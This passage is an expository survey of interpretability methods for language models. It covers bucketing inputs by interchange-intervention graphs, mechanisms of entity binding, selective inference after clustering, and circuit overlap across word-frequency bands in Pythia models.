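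Pîslar and colleagues' solution is a combined causal model, which applies a different hypothesis to each part of the input space. For example, the network might add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6, and all three at once when $X$ is larger. Assigning every input to the trivial model would give perfect accuracy but no information. They therefore measure both faithfulness, using IIA, and strength, the share of inputs they can assign to a non-trivial hypothesis. Raising strength usually lowers faithfulness.

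They build one graph per hypothesis. An edge has weight 1 if the swap works in both directions and 0.5 if it works in one, so the average weight over all pairs in a group is the group's IIA. A greedy algorithm then divides the inputs, given a minimum faithfulness $\lambda$:

1. For each hypothesis, sort the unassigned inputs by how many connections they have in its graph.
2. Go down the list and add each input to the group if the group's average weight stays at or above $\lambda$.
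3. Keep the largest group found for any hypothesis, assign its inputs to that hypothesis, and start again with the rest.
4. When no hypothesis can take any more inputs, give what is left to the trivial model.

Their illustration has eight inputs, two hypotheses and $\lambda=0.4$. In the first hypothesis's graph, the 28 pairs have a total weight of 8. Their average of 0.29 is below $\lambda$, so the hypothesis is not faithful enough for all eight inputs. The algorithm finds five inputs whose ten pairs have a total weight of 4.5, or 0.45 on average. The second hypothesis has no connections among the other three inputs, so the algorithm assigns them to the trivial model, and the coverage is five eighths.

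Pîslar and colleagues applied the algorithm to layer 7 for the sums. Combined models covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the required faithfulness was 0.9 or more, but at 0.8 the difference disappeared. They found the same pattern on a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluates logical expressions, and which has only 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect faithfulness, some combinations covered 75% or 88% of the inputs, while their components alone covered half or less. At 0.8, single hypotheses already covered all the inputs.

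Some of this advantage is guaranteed, because the algorithm starts from the largest group that any single hypothesis can explain and only adds to it, so a combination cannot do worse than its best component. The size of the gain is more informative, but even a wrong hypothesis will explain a few inputs by chance, especially when there are only 64 inputs. The groups also have no descriptions. A list of 300 sums assigned to "$X+Y$ first" doesn't show what those sums have in common or which group a new sum would belong to.

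### Bucketing

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a classifier to answer that question. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task that the model does reliably and keep only the inputs it gets right, so that a failed swap counts against the hypothesis and not the model.
2. Find a location for the hypothesised variable, with DAS or by swapping whole activation vectors. The interesting cases are those with an IIA well above chance but well below 1.
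3. Swap between all pairs of inputs, build the interchangeability graph and extract dense groups, called target buckets. Whatever remains forms the "other" bucket.
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input, either from hand-labelled properties of the input or from the model's internal features.

A bucket needs a density of at least 0.98, which means that at least 98% of its pairs have an edge. Requiring a perfect clique would let one failed swap exclude an input. A bucket of 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs, so up to 24 can lack an edge. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most edges, repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest, and stops when any addition would take it below 0.98. It keeps the largest of the ten results, removes those inputs from the graph, and can then search for another bucket.

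Their first test is a logic task with a known structure. GPT-2 reads six symbols, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and must say whether the following is true:

$$o_5=(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$$

where $o_1$ means $t_2\neq t_4$, $o_2$ means $t_0\neq t_5$, and $o_3$ means $t_1=t_3$. The fine-tuned model is right 99.7% of the time. Its answers cannot reveal how it computes them, because $(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee o_3)$ is true in exactly the same cases.

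Li and colleagues started with a deliberately crude hypothesis with only one variable, the answer $o_5$. As expected, DAS located it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found an earlier location with an IIA of about 0.78. When they built the graph for this earlier location, the target bucket consisted mostly of inputs where $o_1\wedge o_2$ is false, and the other bucket mostly of inputs where it is true.

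Call that missing variable $o_4=o_1\wedge o_2$. The buckets make sense if the location really holds $o_3$. When $o_4$ is false, the answer is the same as $o_3$, so a location that holds $o_3$ looks as if it held the answer. An idealised calculation supports this reading. If $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each true half the time, $o_4$ is true a quarter of the time, and swapping $o_3$ gives these results:

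| $o_4$ in the two inputs | $o_3$ in the source | Share of swaps | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False in both | either | 56.25% | source's $o_3$ | source's $o_3$ |
| True in both | either | 6.25% | true | true |
| Different | true | 18.75% | true | true |
| Different | false | 18.75% | source's $o_4$ | base's $o_4$ |

The prediction fails only in the last row, which gives an IIA of 81%, close to the measured 78%. The measured value is therefore nearly what one would expect from a different variable, though it could have been mistaken for a noisy success.

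The high IIA within the second bucket (second row) is not evidence about what the location holds. Whenever $o_4$ is true, the answer is true, so no swap within this bucket should change the answer, and none does. The evidence for $o_4$ comes from the failures of swaps between the buckets.

Li and colleagues then added $o_4$ to the hypothesis and repeated the procedure. DAS found $o_4$ almost perfectly at one location and less well at an earlier one. Bucketing the inputs for the earlier location gave a target bucket in which $o_1$ was always false. They take this to suggest that $o_4$ is built from $o_1$ and $o_2$. The two passes recover the hierarchy from $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ through $o_4$ to $o_5$, and they conclude that the model uses $(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$ rather than the equivalent formula.

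The second pass is harder to interpret than the first. A separate search located $o_1$ at the same place, and by the reasoning above, a location that holds $o_1$ should split the inputs by $o_2$, the part it lacks. Inputs with $o_1$ false would pass the test anyway, because swapping "false" for "false" changes nothing. Swapping $o_4$ at its own location works almost perfectly, which is better evidence for the hierarchy. A search for $o_1\vee o_3$, which appears only in the rival formula, would test the conclusion more directly.

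### Retrieving an item from a list

The logic task was built to have missing variables. For a more natural case, Li and colleagues studied entity binding in Gemma-2-2B. In each prompt, ten people each fill a container with a drink ("John fills a cup with beer"), and the model must answer a question such as who filled the cup. According to the positional hypothesis, the model finds the position of the clause the question is about, then retrieves the answer from that position.

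They took 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly and swapped the whole layer-15 activation vector at the last prompt token between pairs of them. Only 24% of the pairs had an edge. The target bucket contained mainly prompts about the first three clauses or the last one, and the other bucket contained prompts about the middle clauses. The largest clique in a random graph with the same number of vertices and edges would have only seven or eight members, so chance would not explain a bucket of dozens of prompts.

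They tried two classifiers to see whether the division holds for new prompts. One used only the position in question and learned the rule just described. The other used sparse autoencoder features.

| Classifier's input | IIA within the predicted bucket | Density of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the clause | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

The density is lower than the IIA because an edge requires success in both directions. If each direction works 90% of the time independently, both work 81% of the time. Most of these successes come from informative swaps. Among prompts about four different positions, about a quarter of pairs ask about the same position and should keep their answers, so the rest of the 81% must come from pairs whose answers should change.

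Li and colleagues infer from the second row that the model's own representations encode the boundary between the buckets. This is plausible, but a stricter classifier can also raise the density by accepting fewer prompts, so the comparison depends on how many each classifier accepts. The classifiers' accuracy at predicting cluster labels can be uninformative for other reasons too, so the IIA on new prompts is better evidence.

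Bucketing shows that the positional hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, but not what the model does there. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found this failure by checking each position, and explain it with two further mechanisms. The lexical mechanism looks for the clause containing the thing named in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model picked up earlier. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes the lexical mechanism as perhaps the most intuitive of the three.

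On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of prompts for which a swap makes them disagree:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
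| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

When the last token's activations are moved from the source to the base, the model's answer shows which mechanism prevailed. The model answers "jam", which is second in the base, if the activations carry the position of the clause, "ale" if they carry the name Ann, and "pie" if they carry a pointer to "pie". If the swap has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

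In lists of 20 clauses, position almost completely determined the answer at the start and end, but only about 20% of answers in the middle followed it exactly. Many of the others came from nearby clauses, as though the model represented position only approximately. The pattern held on two tasks in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In two of those models, it held on all ten tasks.

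The answer's position in its clause determines which of the other mechanisms helps. These models read from left to right, so the word "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" cannot carry information about "tea", which comes later. The model therefore can't use the lexical mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?" and relies on the reflexive one instead. The word "tea" carries a pointer back to "Tim", and the model retrieves that pointer when asked about tea. When the answer comes last in its clause, the model mainly uses the lexical mechanism, and when it comes in the middle, it uses both.

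A swap that makes the model output "pie" could have carried over the finished answer rather than a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the source so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the base. Carrying over the finished answer should make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point at. The model did not output "cod", but it did when they made the same swap one layer later, so it can output a word absent from the base. This is good evidence that the earlier layer holds a pointer.

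They then fitted a model that adds up the three contributions to the score of each clause $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, and the other two each add a weight to a single clause. The table shows how well this model and some simpler versions match the answer probabilities of Gemma-2-2B on one task, measured as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The columns give the answer's place within its clause.

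| Version | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the full model scores 0.95 on average, compared with 0.44 for exact position, which earlier work had assumed. Blurring the position alone raises the average to about 0.76, more than half of the gain, and the other two mechanisms account for the rest. The scores describe averages over 150 swaps for each combination of clauses, and single answers would be harder to predict.

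Prompts about the ends of the list fit the definition of a regime fairly well, because one mechanism mostly determines the output. Prompts about the middle don't fit it, because several contributions add up on the same prompt. This may help explain why the circuits that Rai and colleagues extracted for the last of eight positions often failed on other positions, though they used different prompts and a different method.

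### A bucket that says little

Li and colleagues' last case is factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts such as "People in Paris speak". A city's activations also carry its country, continent and time zone, and the researchers wanted a set of directions that carries only the language. They trained a variant of DAS so that swapping these directions would change the model's answer about language to that of the source city without changing its other answers.

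It worked badly on new pairs of cities, where the IIA was 14.3%, and only about 10% of pairs had an edge in the graph. But bucketing revealed one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a diffuse group with a very low IIA. A classifier on sparse-autoencoder features predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions distinguish a few large language groups rather than representing language in general.

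A simpler explanation is that the directions have no influence on the answer. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so such directions would also score about 100% within each language and fail between languages. They would also produce a sparse graph like this one. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a fifth Spanish-speaking, about 10% of pairs would share one of these languages. The graph therefore gives no reason to think that the directions carry information about even English or Spanish. One could check by swapping between an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking city and recording whether the answer changes.

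The entity-binding bucket avoids this problem because it spans four positions, and most swaps within it are supposed to change the answer. It would help to report each bucket's IIA on only the pairs where the hypothesis predicts a change.

### Limits of the approach

Bucketing needs a hypothesis and a location, whereas k-means needs only a list of numbers. Li and colleagues accept this and describe their method as a structured search, not an automatic way to interpret a network. In the logic task, someone still had to look at the buckets and recognise $o_1\wedge o_2$. A different hypothesis or location would have produced different buckets, so the model may just store the variable elsewhere for an input left out of a bucket. Most of the hypotheses they tried had a single variable, and they expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

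A successful test also covers only values that the network produces on real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls the corresponding relation an interchange abstraction and classes it as weaker than one that holds for arbitrary values. This limit matters little for grouping real inputs, but it means a perfect clique does not prove that the hypothesis describes the network in general.

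The number of swaps grows with the square of the number of inputs. There are 261,632 ordered pairs for 512 prompts and nearly 100 million for 10,000. Geiger and colleagues ran 154 sets of experiments, one for each combination of a hypothesised variable and a layer of BERT. Each set took 1.15 hours on average, for a total of about a week of computing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) estimates how well a hypothesis fits from a random sample of interventions. This takes much less computing, but an average over randomly sampled pairs does not identify a clique, because a clique depends on the results for every pair inside it.

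Even with the complete graph, finding the largest clique is computationally infeasible in general, so both algorithms use heuristics. A search that starts from an input with many edges may still end with a small group if that input's neighbours have few edges among themselves. Starting from ten inputs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Cliques can also overlap. If the first location in the logic task holds $o_3$, all inputs with $o_3$ true form a clique that contains half the data and includes inputs from both buckets. The algorithm reports the larger clique and removes its members from the graph, so the result doesn't show the overlap.

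The "other" bucket contains the inputs left over from the search. A low IIA there shows that the hypothesis fails on these inputs, but they may follow one different mechanism, several, or a mixture. In the entity-binding task, a second round could test the lexical hypothesis on the middle positions. But if the model combines three signals on each of these prompts, perhaps no single-mechanism hypothesis will reach a density of 0.98 on them.

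## Statistical errors when the same data are clustered and tested

Researchers often describe clusters by testing which features differ between them. When the same data were used to form the clusters, ordinary tests find differences even if the data contain no real groups, so a small p-value doesn't show that the clusters are real. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. Ordinary tests calculate it on the assumption that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the data, but a clustering algorithm uses the data to choose groups that differ.

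In statistics, double dipping means using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) traces warnings about the practice to the 1940s and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

### A hundred draws from one distribution

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We then split them at the median, which is close to what k-means with $k=2$ would do. The upper half has a mean of about $\sqrt{2/\pi}=0.80$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1-2/\pi}=0.60$. The lower half has a mean of about −0.80 and the same standard deviation. The t statistic divides the gap between the means by its standard error:

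$$t=\frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/50+1/50}}\approx 13$$

For groups fixed in advance, this would give a p-value of about $10^{-23}$, but all the numbers came from one distribution. The gap is large because we sorted the numbers before comparing them, and the standard error is small because each half covers only part of the range. More data makes the problem worse, and with 10,000 draws $t$ is about 132.

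It is fairer to compare the gap with those from other samples split in the same way. Those gaps average about 1.6 and typically vary by about 0.12, so a gap of 1.6 is unremarkable, while one of 2.5 would be surprising.

In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) ran a similar simulation 2,000 times. They used hierarchical clustering to split data from one normal distribution into two groups, and the t-test gave too many false positives. Neufeld and colleagues tested 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference between two groups 90% of the time. After clustering, the intervals contained it 91% of the time when the signal was strong, 86% when it was moderate and only 37% when there was none. Ordinary methods are therefore least reliable when it is doubtful that the clusters are real, which is when a researcher most needs a test.

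### Why splitting the sample does not help

*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2022) shows that testing on new data, the usual protection against fitting noise in machine learning, fails here. Suppose we find the median of 50 draws, which will be near 0, and use it to split 50 new draws into those above it and those below. The group means are again about 0.80 and −0.80, and $t$ is about 9, because each new draw's own value still determines its group, even though the new draws had no effect on where the cut fell.

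Gao and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets, each with points from a single two-dimensional cloud. They clustered a training set and gave each test point the label of the training points nearest to it. An ordinary test for a difference between the clusters, applied to the test points, rejected the true hypothesis of no difference far too often. Chen and Witten (2022) found the same with k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*.

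### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to compare the data only with datasets that would have produced the same clusters. This approach, called selective inference, accounts for how the researcher came to ask the question. If $D$ is the distance between the means of two clusters and $d$ is its observed value, the p-value is

$$p=P\big(D\ge d\;\big|\;\text{the algorithm returns these two clusters}\big)$$

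calculated as if the two clusters had the same true mean. To make the calculation feasible, Gao and colleagues also hold everything except $D$ fixed, including the arrangement of points within each cluster. One can picture sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and rerunning the algorithm at every distance. If $S$ is the set of distances at which it still returns the same two clusters, then

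$$p=\frac{P(D\ge d \text{ and } D\in S)}{P(D\in S)}$$

Suppose the data have one feature and the clusters are 4 standard errors apart. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 6.33 in 100,000. Suppose also that the algorithm would return these clusters only if they were at least 3.8 standard errors apart. With no real difference, a distance that large has a probability of 14.47 in 100,000, so the selective p-value is 6.33 / 14.47, or 0.44. The clusters had to be almost this far apart to appear at all, so the distance is no evidence of a real difference. If the algorithm would return them at any distance of at least one standard error, which has a probability of 0.32, the selective p-value is 0.0002.

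The method's main weakness is that a large selective p-value doesn't show that two clusters are the same. The p-value is also large when the groups are real but a slightly smaller distance would have changed the clusters. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. For two clusters of the same species, the selective p-value was rightly large, at 0.59, while the ordinary one was 0.004. But three pairs of clusters from different species, which looked clearly separate on a plot, also had selective p-values between 0.07 and 0.71.

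The method assumes that each data point is a true mean plus independent, normally distributed noise of known variance. If these assumptions hold and there are no groups, 5% of the p-values fall below 0.05, as they should. The assumptions suit laboratory measurements better than activations. A network usually computes the same activations for the same input, so the "noise" must represent variation between inputs of the same kind, and there is no general reason to expect that variation to be normally distributed.

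Chen and Witten adapted the test to k-means. The algorithm can reach the same final clusters through too many sequences of assignments to list, so they condition on the whole sequence, comparing the data only with datasets on which k-means would have assigned every point to the same cluster at every step. This keeps the false positive rate correct but discards more information, so the test misses more real differences.

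Researchers interpreting a cluster usually want to know which features set it apart. In *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, Chen and Gao (2023) developed a test for one feature at a time. They simulated two groups that differed in only two of ten correlated features and clustered the data with k-means. Over 1,500 datasets, an ordinary test often found differences in features whose true means did not differ, while the p-values of their test had the correct distribution. Correlation makes this error more likely because clusters that separate the data by one feature also partly separate it by the features correlated with it.

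Hivert and colleagues also proposed a test for a single feature, and a separate one that checks whether the feature's distribution has more than one peak. The peak test can miss real groups that overlap. For example, two equally common, normally distributed groups with the same standard deviation form a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

### Estimating the noise

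In practice nobody knows the variance of the noise, and estimating it within the clusters brings back the original problem. In the example with 100 draws, the standard deviation within the halves is 0.60, but the true value is 1. Estimating it from all the data together avoids this, but overstates the noise if there are real groups. For two groups of equal size with means 5 apart and a standard deviation of 1 each, the overall standard deviation is about 2.7.

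In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) measured how estimating the noise affects Chen and Witten's test at the 5% level. With noise estimated within clusters, the test rejected 16.1% of true hypotheses of no difference. With noise estimated from all the data, it detected only 18% of real differences in one setting, compared with 78% when it used the true noise values. The ordinary test rejected 85% to 100% of true hypotheses of no difference across their simulations.

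Their new test randomly rearranges the points in the two clusters while keeping the points' overall mean and covariance fixed, so it does not need to estimate the noise. It reruns the clustering on each arrangement and keeps the arrangements that produce the same two clusters. The p-value is the share of these in which the clusters are at least as well separated as in the real data. The test rejected 5.7% of 900 true null hypotheses, and chance could explain the difference from the 5% target. In the same setting, it detected 99% of the real differences.

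One of their examples uses 75 negative reviews of birth-control drugs, each represented by 20 numbers derived from a language model's embedding. Such embeddings are similar to the representations in earlier sections. K-means divided the reviews into groups of 41 and 34. The ordinary p-value for a difference between the groups was $8.7\times10^{-14}$, while the new test gave 0.14. On reviews of drugs for depression, birth control and acne, the new test found a difference between every pair of clusters, with p-values of 0.005 or less.

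The new test still assumes normally distributed data, and it gave too many false positives when Chen and Gao combined heavy-tailed data with average-linkage clustering. The two clusters must together contain at least two more points than there are features, so a researcher would first have to reduce the dimension of activations that have thousands of features. The p-value also doesn't account for how the researcher chose the two clusters, so it isn't valid if they test only the two that look most separate.

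*Conditional Selective Inference for the Selected Groups in Panel Data* (2025) extends selective inference to k-means groups in repeated measurements of the same units. Chen and Gao also cite 2026 papers on selective inference for clusters in a neural network's learned representation and for analyses with several steps.

Data thinning splits each value instead of the sample. If $x$ is normal with known variance, one can draw independent normal noise $w$ with the same variance, cluster the values $x+w$ and test the values $x-w$. The covariance of $x+w$ and $x-w$ is $\mathrm{Var}(x)-\mathrm{Var}(w)=0$, so the value that determines a point's group is independent of the value used in the test. But this too requires knowing the variance of $x$. When Chen and Gao estimated it from all the data, the method was overcautious and rejected only about 2% of true null hypotheses.

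### When predicting cluster membership is evidence

Double dipping also occurs with classifiers. A researcher might cluster activations, train a probe to predict the cluster labels from the same activations, and take an accuracy of 99% as a sign that the clusters are real. But the labels are a function of the activations, so the probe has only to learn the rule that produced them. With two k-means clusters, this rule is linear. A point $x$ belongs to the cluster with centre $c_1$ rather than $c_2$ when

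$$2(c_1-c_2)\cdot x>\lVert c_1\rVert^2-\lVert c_2\rVert^2$$

A linear probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy on any data, including new data that the researcher assigns to the nearest centre. In the example with 100 draws, the rule "above the median" classifies every draw correctly.

Predicting the labels from an earlier layer or the original input is not much better evidence of separate regimes. The network computes the clustered activations from these, so they also determine the labels. If a simple classifier succeeds, the boundary between the clusters is easy to describe. This is useful for interpretation, but such a boundary may not separate two regimes, as with the split by $t$ in the toy example.

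A classifier's accuracy is informative when the labels come from a source other than the features it uses. For example, the labels for Li and colleagues' buckets came from the results of swaps, and nothing guaranteed that the model's features would predict them. If the labels were unrelated to the features, a classifier tested on 200 new prompts, split equally between two groups, would be right about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 90% would therefore be strong evidence that the features and labels are related.

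The new prompts must not have been used to form the groups. With bucketing, a prompt's label depends on swaps with all the other prompts, so a researcher should divide the prompts first and run separate swaps within each part. It also helps to compare the classifier with one that sees only an obvious cue, such as prompt length, because the connection may be trivial.

### Comparing error rates

Testing whether a model makes more errors in one cluster than in another is valid if the errors played no part in forming or choosing the clusters. Suppose a researcher clusters activations, keeps the centres fixed and assigns each of 1,000 new inputs to its nearest centre. The model gets 24 of 200 inputs wrong in one cluster (12%) and 40 of 800 in the rest (5%). The difference of 7 percentage points has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

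This works, although splitting the sample failed for the draws, because the researcher assigns the inputs by their activations and tests a different quantity, their errors. If errors were unrelated to activations, groups formed from the activations would differ in error rate only by chance. The same applies to the effects of an intervention, as long as the researcher doesn't use those effects to assign the inputs.

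Methods such as Domino don't meet this condition because they use the classifier's errors to form their slices. Applying Domino's full rule to new images would again group errors together, so a test of a Domino slice has to assign the new images by their embeddings alone.

New data are unnecessary if errors had no influence on the analysis, but in practice they often influence it. A researcher may try several layers, distances and numbers of clusters and keep the combination that separates errors best. If the researcher tried nine values of $k$ and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 37%. The real tests would overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

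Selective inference can account for the choice of $k$ if a program makes that choice. The program then counts as part of the clustering algorithm, and Chen and Gao's test can rerun the whole algorithm on every rearranged dataset. But a test can't rerun a choice made by human judgement, as when Delzer and Bender drew SpRAy's clusters by hand after trying many settings.

### Stable clusters

Another common check is to draw new samples from the data, cluster each one and see whether the same groups appear. Unstable clusters are a bad sign because they depend on which inputs happened to be in the sample. But stable clusters need not correspond to real groups. If we resample the 100 draws and split each new sample at its median, the cut moves only slightly, and about 96 of the original points stay on the same side. With 10,000 draws, more than 99% would stay.

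The shape of the data explains much of this. In a round two-dimensional cloud, k-means can cut in any direction, so the clusters change from one sample to the next. In a long, narrow cloud, k-means nearly always cuts across the middle. Activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others, so even a single group of inputs can produce stable clusters.

### Searching for the worst cluster

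A researcher who looks through many clusters for one with a high error rate will usually find one. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% everywhere and there are 25 clusters, each with 40 test inputs. On average, the worst cluster will have an observed error rate of about 20%, because choosing the cluster with the highest observed rate favours chance errors as well as any real differences.

This is called the winner's curse. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues where all the candidates had the same true value, the ordinary 90% interval for the highest estimate contained that value in less than 1% of datasets.

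The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of clusters. With 25 clusters, each one has to be significant at 0.2% instead of 5%. This controls the overall chance of a false alarm, but the corrected intervals are least reliable when a researcher has picked the wrong cluster. Neufeld and colleagues simulated candidates of which only one was truly high. The corrected 90% intervals contained the true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where a wrong candidate ranked highest.

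It is simpler to choose the worst cluster on one set of inputs and measure its error rate on another. In the example with 25 clusters, the expected error rate on the second set is 10%, however high it was on the first.

### A protocol

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labelled inputs and wants to know whether a model fails more often in some region of its activation space. Before any analysis, the researcher divides the inputs at random into three parts. Closely related inputs, such as prompts from the same template, should stay in the same part, as each patient's scans did in the study of Alzheimer's disease.

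| Inputs | What the researcher does | What may influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 for exploration | Chooses the layer, scaling, distance, algorithm and number of clusters, then fixes the centres | Anything, including errors |
| 2,000 for selection | Assigns each input to the nearest centre, chooses one cluster and writes down a prediction about it | Activations for the assignment, errors for the choice |
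| 3,000 for the test | Assigns each input to the nearest centre and tests the prediction once | Activations for the assignment, errors only for the test |

Suppose there are 25 clusters, and in the selection data the worst one has 18 errors among 80 inputs (22.5%). The researcher predicts that its error rate in the test data will be higher than that of the other clusters combined. In the test data, the cluster has 18 errors among 120 inputs (15%) and the rest have 230 among 2,880 (8%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 13.5. The drop from 22.5% to 15% is unsurprising because the researcher chose the cluster for its high rate in the selection data, so 15% is the figure to report.

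Other questions need small changes:

- To compare local classifiers, train them on the exploration and selection inputs and score them on the test inputs. Put a random-partition baseline through the same steps.
- To test an intervention, assign the test inputs to clusters before running it, so that its effects can't influence the assignment.
- To test whether the clusters differ in the activations themselves, run the chosen algorithm again on the test inputs and apply selective inference to the new clusters. An ordinary test would fail even on these inputs.

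If the prediction fails and the researcher changes the clusters in response, the 3,000 test inputs become exploration data, so the researcher needs new inputs for the next test.

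## When clusters do not match mechanisms

Clusters can pass all of these statistical checks and still not match the model's mechanisms. A clustering can split one mechanism across several clusters, as SpRAy did with the source tags, or merge several mechanisms into one cluster, as k-means did in the toy example.

### A copying task with rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies the splitting error by varying the inputs to a fixed copying task. After a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should answer "D". Each real prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again.

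They counted how often each word occurs in the training data of the Pythia models and sorted the words into four frequency bands. Each band has 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from one band. The fifth condition, the control, draws words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every band, while the smallest answered 30% to 67% correctly. To extract circuits, they used ACDC, which tries removing the model's edges one at a time. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output probabilities hardly change, ACDC leaves the edge out of the circuit. They ran three extractions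 for each model and condition, each on new prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

The table shows the average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the edges of two circuits, and the average accuracy of a circuit on new prompts when all edges outside the circuit are ablated.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
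| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands. The confidence interval for this gap excludes zero in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects. In the largest model, only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions. Yet a circuit loses only one to three points of accuracy, on average, when it is applied to another band. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialization for circuits that differ in this way when tests find no reliable difference in what they compute. Comparing only the edges could therefore mislead someone into concluding that the model has separate circuits for rare and common words.

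Redundancy in a model can cause clusters not to match mechanisms. Suppose a model has two paths, P and Q, either of which is enough to copy a word, and ACDC drops any path whose removal changes the output by less than 0.001. With common words, removing P changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC drops P and then has to keep Q. With rare words, removing P changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps P and can then drop Q. The two resulting circuits don't overlap, even though each works on both kinds of words.

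Repeated extractions from the same band fit this explanation. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions for a band, yet circuits did almost equally well on the test prompts of the other extractions, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

### Testing the edges that differ

The averages in the table don't show that transfer was largely one-way. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size. The rarest band's circuits kept 3.2% of the model's edges, the most common band's kept 2.5%, and the larger circuits contain most of the edges of the smaller ones. Transfer can therefore be one-way because one circuit is more complete, even if both bands use the same mechanism. This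 explanation may not apply to the one-way pairs Rai and colleagues found, because they compared circuits of equal size.

To test the edges that differ between bands, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the universal core, the edges selected in all five conditions. They added the edges they call band-specific and measured how much accuracy rose on that band ($\Delta_{\text{own}}$) and on the others ($\Delta_{\text{other}}$):

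$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average }\Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}}$$

A value of 1 means the edges help every band equally. The measured values ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest.

They report elsewhere that band-specific edges, which they define as those selected in only one condition, add almost nothing. But in every model, $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ equals the whole difference between the universal core and the full circuit, which is 0.76 in the largest model. The added edges were therefore probably all those outside the core, including many that several bands share, which makes the result less surprising.

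Simpler and stronger evidence comes from the four models above 70M parameters, where the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Almost all of a circuit's performance thus comes from edges that most conditions share. The universal core also contains most of the known copying mechanism, in which some attention heads record which word came before each position, and others, called induction heads, use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

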